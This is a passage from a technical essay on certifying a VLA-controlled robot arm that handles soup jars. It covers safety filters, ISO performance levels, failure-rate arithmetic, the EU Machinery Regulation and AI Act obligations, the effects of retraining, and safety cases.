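| Keep-out rule | yes, once the forbidden column is known | position of the laptop, and size and position of the jar | yes, if the arm stops before the column and holds the jar |
| Lid rule | yes, with an automaton that selects the constraint | hinge angle, and whether the arm holds the jar | yes while the jar is on the table; an open jar in the air has to be set down |

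The distance rule suits a filter best because checking it requires only positions and speeds, and stopping usually satisfies it. For the keep-out rule, the filter also depends on the software that recognises the laptop. Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the perception system never underestimates the size of an obstacle.

None of the filters above checks the order of events, but an engineer could turn the lid rule into a limit on position. While the hinge sensor reads "open", the filter would keep a held jar within, say, one centimetre of where it stood. This would also prevent the robot from dragging the open jar, which the lid rule allows.

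*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system, Safety Chip, that tracks temporal-logic rules and rejects high-level actions that would break them. A VLA outputs motions rather than named actions such as "lift the jar", so a position limit would suit the soup arm better.

### Do filters close the gap?

Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield certifiable because it accounts for delays and measurement errors and because they can prove its safety. They have a good case, since the proof covers any policy, however large, and lets engineers examine braking, sensor delay and how fast people move instead of billions of network parameters. Engineers can measure braking and sensor delay, and set a conservative limit for human speed. The filter's software, sensors and brakes still need their own safety ratings.

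The opposing view is that filters protect only against the hazards their designers represented, which mostly involve geometry and energy. Tsai and colleagues give an example similar to the laptop's power cable, in which a robot moves a lamp and pulls a glass pitcher off the table because the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle. They also cite 30 trials of a walking robot whose filter inferred its rules from camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct one.

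Safety filters are also weak at limiting force on objects. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins, ends or changes from sticking to sliding. All three can happen while the arm closes a lid.

The objection is right about unrecognised hazards, but it understates what filters can cover. A filter can use the hinge angle, which is neither a distance nor an energy, as long as a sensor measures it and the arm has a safe response. A well-instrumented workplace can meet both conditions for the distance rule and the impact part of the contact rule, and in that case a filter is a better basis for safety than any feasible number of test runs. The lamp cord fails the first condition, and an open jar already in the air may fail the second.

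Researchers have also built filters for hazards that are hard to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, to calculate when a spill or a toppling object can still be prevented. The filter prevented spills on a physical robot, whether a learned policy or a human was controlling it. However, the paper leaves theoretical and statistical assurances to future work, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations unlike those it was trained on. Such a filter covers more hazards, but it was supposed to make verifying the policy unnecessary, and it now depends on an unverified network itself.

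## What certification asks for and where the formal argument stops

The people who certify the machine decide whether a filter may depend on an unverified network. Several parties share the certification of the soup arm, and none of them certifies the VLA on its own.

### Who certifies what

The arm's maker assesses the arm alone, under ISO 10218-1, which treats a robot as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025). The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines that term as an assembly that "cannot in itself perform a specific application". A Franka arm with no gripper, jar or task fits the definition.

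The integrator turns the arm into a working installation and assesses the whole under ISO 10218-2. The integrator identifies the hazards, reduces the risks, tests the result and declares that the machine complies with the law. The CE marking on European machinery records the manufacturer's declaration, not an official's approval. A company that builds the soup installation for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

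Third-party assessment is compulsory only for certain machinery. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six such categories, two of which concern machine learning. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists assessment procedures that range from internal production control, which the manufacturer carries out, to the examination of a product type and the verification of a single unit.

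The VLA's developer has no separate role in this scheme unless it sells the network separately as a safety component. The integrator is responsible for how the network behaves in the installation, even without access to the training data.

### Applications instead of robots

ISO defines a robot application as the robot with its gripper and sensors, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting equipment. Whether a person can safely work beside the robot depends on all of these. ISO 10218-2 therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" and allows only applications to be validated as collaborative. The soup jar is a workpiece, so replacing it with a knife creates a different application, even if the arm and the network stay the same.

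This scheme suits a VLA poorly, because one network can perform many tasks and a worker can request a new one in a sentence. The European Union requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Somebody will predictably ask the soup arm for a knife. The integrator could limit the arm to a fixed list of instructions and objects, but this would give up much of the flexibility that makes a VLA attractive. The list would also belong in the handbook that the integrator must give the user, which, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains the intended use and its limits.

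ISO 10218-2 does not apply to consumer products, healthcare or service robots in places open to the public. In workplaces, it does not cover the hazards of food processing, uses with hygiene requirements, or inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. Hot soup may belong in that last group. The standard therefore does not apply to a robot arm that handles soup in a family home. A company kitchen could use the standard for collisions but would need others for hygiene and possibly for spilled soup. For skin contact with a hot jar, ISO 10218-2 refers to a separate standard, ISO 13732-1.

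The chapter on verification and validation covers protective devices, the settings of safety functions and the biomechanical limits. A 35-page annex describes the methods. The table of contents has no heading on machine learning.

### Performance levels and trial hours

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk, as with the protective stop that halts the arm when a scanner detects a person. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades these functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e, according to how often they may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to work when needed.

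The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for all safety-related control functions, along with an architecture in which a single fault does not disable the function. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition sets a default level for each function instead: PL c for the emergency stop, and PL d for the protective stop and for keeping to a reduced speed. The weakest robots, in Class I, usually need only PL b. A designer may deviate from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. (IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but the contents page of ISO 10218-2 marks it as normative, or binding.)

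To test such a rate by trial alone, an engineer can apply the 3/n bound to hours instead of runs. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the failure-free time needed to support the rate with 95% confidence is:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | One arm running without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
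| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |

A single failure during the PL d trial would raise the required test time from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 arms could collect 3 million hours in 125 days, but all of them would have to run the same policy in conditions like those of later use. A developer who released a new version every month would need about 4,100 arms to complete the trial before the next release.

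Engineers instead establish PL d by adding up the failure rates of the parts in the chain, which they know from component data. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller at 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the switches and brakes at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, well within PL d. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product specialists at an automation company, reports that the draft of the new edition accepted a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ as an alternative to the fault-tolerant architecture.

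### Why policies and components are hard to compare

These rates can be compared only loosely with benchmark results. The fine-tuned π0.5 broke a rule in 17.5% of its rollouts on the original versions of Peng and colleagues' tasks. If each rollout took 100 seconds, that would be about six violations per hour, or six million times the limit for PL d.

The comparison is only illustrative, because one figure counts dangerous moves by the policy, such as moving towards a person's hand, and the other counts component failures that prevent the protective stop from working. If the policy makes a dangerous move six times an hour and the filter stops the arm each time, nobody is hurt. Even a policy that made dangerous moves constantly could cause an accident only when the protection had failed, provided that the filter covers the hazard. A failure rate for the filter can therefore support a safety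 claim without any failure rate for the policy.

The failures also have different causes. A worn relay fails at an unpredictable moment, so a constant rate describes it reasonably well. A policy that misreads steam on the lid may fail every time there is steam, and its hourly failure rate would then depend on how often people serve hot soup. Not every violation in a benchmark is an injury, since many of the rules protect only objects.

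Errors in a neural network inside the filter, however, do disable the protection. Suppose a network decides 20 times per second whether a hand is near the jar. If we assume that a hand is always there, that every missed detection is dangerous, and that errors are independent, the network can miss at most one hand in about 72 billion decisions to stay within 10⁻⁶ per hour. Real errors come in bursts and a single missed frame is usually harmless, so the actual requirement is less strict, but no component catalogue lists a figure for it.

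The PL d limit also has to cover hardware failures. Thumm and colleagues' bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for predicted human motion would use up 95% of that limit if an assessor counted it toward the total. The scanner, controller and brakes in the example above would then push the total over the limit.

### Machine learning in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The requirement also covers machinery with such systems built in, but the outside body assesses only those systems.

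The VLA may fall outside this category. If a scanner and a filter with fixed formulas protect the person, the VLA only moves the arm and ensures no safety function. If the integrator relies on the VLA to keep an open jar on the table, the VLA does ensure one. A neural network that tracks the person's hands for the filter would too. This distinction gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of the protective system.

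Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also networks that learned during training and no longer change. Some of the wording supports the narrower reading. The European Union requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour over its life, and a frozen network has no such evolution. But one ground for putting a category on this list is uncertainty in risk assessment methods, which applies to frozen networks too. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a manufacturer with a learned hand tracker would be safer involving an outside body.

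Annex III contains further requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and retain the data for one year after collection.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

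A filter can enforce a movement space because an engineer can write that region as a constraint set. The regulation gives no procedure for deciding whether a motion belongs to the defined task.

Other requirements apply to every control system, whether or not it learns. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the machine must not drop anything it holds, even when the power fails. A VLA is part of the control logic, so the first requirement covers its mistakes even if it is declared to have no safety function. If it pulls a pot of boiling water off the table by a cable that the filter doesn't know about, the machine has not met that requirement. Where the state of the art cannot fully meet an objective, the regulation requires only that the design come as close to it as possible.

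### The AI Act and the missing standards

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds obligations for high-risk systems, including some that serve as safety components. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows that group. Under one of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation do not have a safety function. A VLA that only moves the arm would probably fall outside the group, but a network that recognises the laptop for the filter could fall within it, because the recital covers risks to property.

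Under the amendment, the rules for AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, and those for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission still has to write the machinery rules, and two law firms describe its deadline differently. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the rules must apply from 2 August 2028, whereas Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that they must be adopted by that date. If Orrick's reading is correct, manufacturers might not see the final text until then. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance where those standards cover the relevant requirements, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

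A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard may presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive, which the new regulation replaces in January. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the Commission expects to publish a first list of standards for the regulation before the end of 2026. The list will probably carry over most existing standards, some with restrictions. The Commission showed an example for a standard on two-roll mills that process plastics and rubber, in which the presumption is restricted on points including the reliability of control systems. If ISO 10218 received the same restriction, following it would no longer be enough to presume compliance for the part of the machine where the VLA operates.

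The European Commission has also requested new standards for machinery with self-evolving behaviour. The priority work was due by 20 January 2026, but the standards bodies missed that deadline for some of the requested standards. The follow-up work is due by 20 January 2034.

Standards for walking robots and home robots are even less developed. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was in its final approval stage. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), also found that standards lag behind the technology.

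The main guidance on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that an assessor could certify against. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

### Assessing the soup arm

Suppose a company installs the soup arm in a kitchen that only its adult employees may enter. The company adds a laser scanner, a safety filter and a switch in the latch of every jar.

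| Rule | Existing evidence | What an assessor could accept | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rule | pain limits; collision tests on similar arms | forces and pressures measured in this kitchen; a speed limit enforced at PL d | a complete list of places where the arm could touch someone |
| Distance rule | a binding formula; tests of stopping systems | a scanner with a known failure rate; measured stopping distance; a protective stop at PL d | reliable detection of a seated person's hands |
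| Keep-out rule | tests of filters that recognise objects | a fixed place for the laptop and a software limit that keeps the arm away from it | a failure rate for object recognition |
| Lid rule | simulated runs; an automaton that tracks the lid | a latch switch that blocks lifting | a default performance level; switches in jars from elsewhere |

The distance rule is the easiest to certify because the evidence does not depend on the policy. An assessor can measure how long the arm takes to stop and repeat the calculation. However, a scanner that detects legs doesn't protect someone already seated at the table. If the company uses cameras and a neural network to find the person's hands, the assessor again lacks a failure rate.

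For the contact rule, the assessor needs to know where the arm could hit or trap someone. An integrator can work this out from a programmed path, but a VLA may reach the jar from any side. A practical solution is to confine the arm to a small region, measure the worst points in it and limit the speed throughout the region to what those points allow. The arm will then often move more slowly than necessary.

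The keep-out rule shows that the formula and the law can address different harms. EU law mentions protecting property "where appropriate", but Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. An assessor might therefore spend little time on the laptop and instead ask whether soup could land on a person, which the original rule did not cover.

Engineers have certified rules similar to the lid rule for decades, although it looks the least like conventional machine safety. An interlocking guard, such as the door of a machine tool, must prevent hazardous functions from starting until it is closed and trigger a stop if it opens again. A jar lid is not legally a guard, but the same logic can control lifting. Interlocks also correspond to the stricter formula, "always (on the table or closed)", because they keep monitoring the guard after it first closes. The stop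 would need to change, since an arm holding an open jar in the air should set it down gently instead of simply stopping.

A jar lid has no default performance level, so the integrator has to derive one. ISO 13849-1 bases it on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. A serious scald with frequent exposure leads to PL d if the person has some chance of pulling away, and PL e if they have no realistic chance of avoiding the soup.

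The integrator may be able to avoid much of this work. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where possible before adding protective measures, and to warn users only about the risks that remain. If the company lets the soup cool to a harmless temperature before the arm handles it, a spill can't scald anyone and the lid rule matters only for cleanliness. Cooling the soup would reduce this risk more reliably than any formula or proof, although some customers would want it served hot.

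### Retraining

Fine-tuning the VLA restarts any count of failure-free runs. It also reopens the legal assessment, but only if it counts as a "substantial modification". The Machinery Regulation defines this as a physical or digital change, made after sale or first use, that the manufacturer did not plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that need changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

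Suppose the company fine-tunes the policy on new jars, and the unchanged filter still covers every hazard. This is not a substantial modification, even if the new policy makes dangerous moves more often. If the new policy has the robot carry jars through an area the scanner doesn't cover, the company may have to add a scanner and change the safety controller. That would probably be a substantial modification, and the company would take on the duties of a manufacturer. Monthly updates planned by the original manufacturer are not substantial modifications either, but the manufacturer's risk assessment should have covered them from the start.

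Under the legal test, a change can therefore count as minor even when it invalidates most of the test results. The filter's proof still holds after any retraining. Measured stopping distances also remain valid if the filter limits the speed and the load stays the same. Force measurements remain useful only for contact points that are still the worst cases, and validating each new point takes most of an hour. Statistical bounds on perception errors may also stop holding.

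Changes to the prompt call for the same caution, since rewording the instruction made π0.5 much less reliable in the jar tasks. A company should therefore record the prompt along with the network version.

The regulation requires a log of safety software versions going back five years. This requirement may not cover the VLA if it officially has no safety function. Logging its versions would still be sensible, since accident investigators would want to know which policy was running.

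A policy that keeps learning while it works faces a stricter requirement. Even in a learning phase, the machine must not change its own settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. In practice, such a policy needs a filter that the learning process cannot alter.

### Filter, safety case or new standards

Certifying only the filter is closest to current practice. The assessor treats the VLA as a source of arbitrary motion and checks the sensors, the filter and the brakes, all of which can have known failure rates. The developer can then update the VLA without repeating those checks. But the certificate covers only the hazards the filter represents. A company might also present it as proof that the whole application is safe, although the manufacturer is still legally responsible for errors in the control logic.

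A safety case can cover more. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the soup arm, it would need to support at least these claims:

1. The hazard analysis found the important hazards. The evidence is expert review and records of incidents.
2. The formulas mean what the requirements mean. The evidence is review and test traces.
3. The sensors report the right values often enough. The evidence is error rates measured in this kitchen.
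4. The filter enforces the formulas if the sensors and assumptions are right. The evidence is a mathematical proof.
5. The hardware carries out a stop when the filter requests one. The evidence is component failure rates.
6. People use the kitchen as the assessment assumed. The evidence is access control, training and logs.

The formal argument covers only the claim about the filter. It does not cover how people chose the rules, how the sensors produced their readings, or whether the brakes engage.

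A fair objection to safety cases is that the writer chooses the argument, and nobody has agreed how much statistical evidence is enough for a learned policy. Completing 3,000 runs without a violation, which takes 3.5 days of operation, bounds the violation rate at 0.1% of runs. At 36 runs per hour, this bound still allows 0.036 violations per hour, which is 36,000 times the PL d limit. That rate may be acceptable for violations that scratch tableware, but not for those that scald people.

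New standards would give assessors common thresholds and manufacturers a presumption of conformity. But the first deadline for standards on self-evolving machinery has passed, and the people who write them need experience from real installations. Waiting for the standards also doesn't stop companies from deploying robots under the current rules, since most machinery needs no outside assessment.

For a workplace, the strongest approach combines a certified filter against collisions and crushing with a safety case for everything else, and restricts the task until the remaining hazards are mild. The soup arm, for example, could be limited to cooled soup, known jars and a fixed list of instructions. In a home, the case for waiting is much stronger, because children, visitors and unfamiliar objects undermine most of these restrictions and ISO 10218 does not apply.
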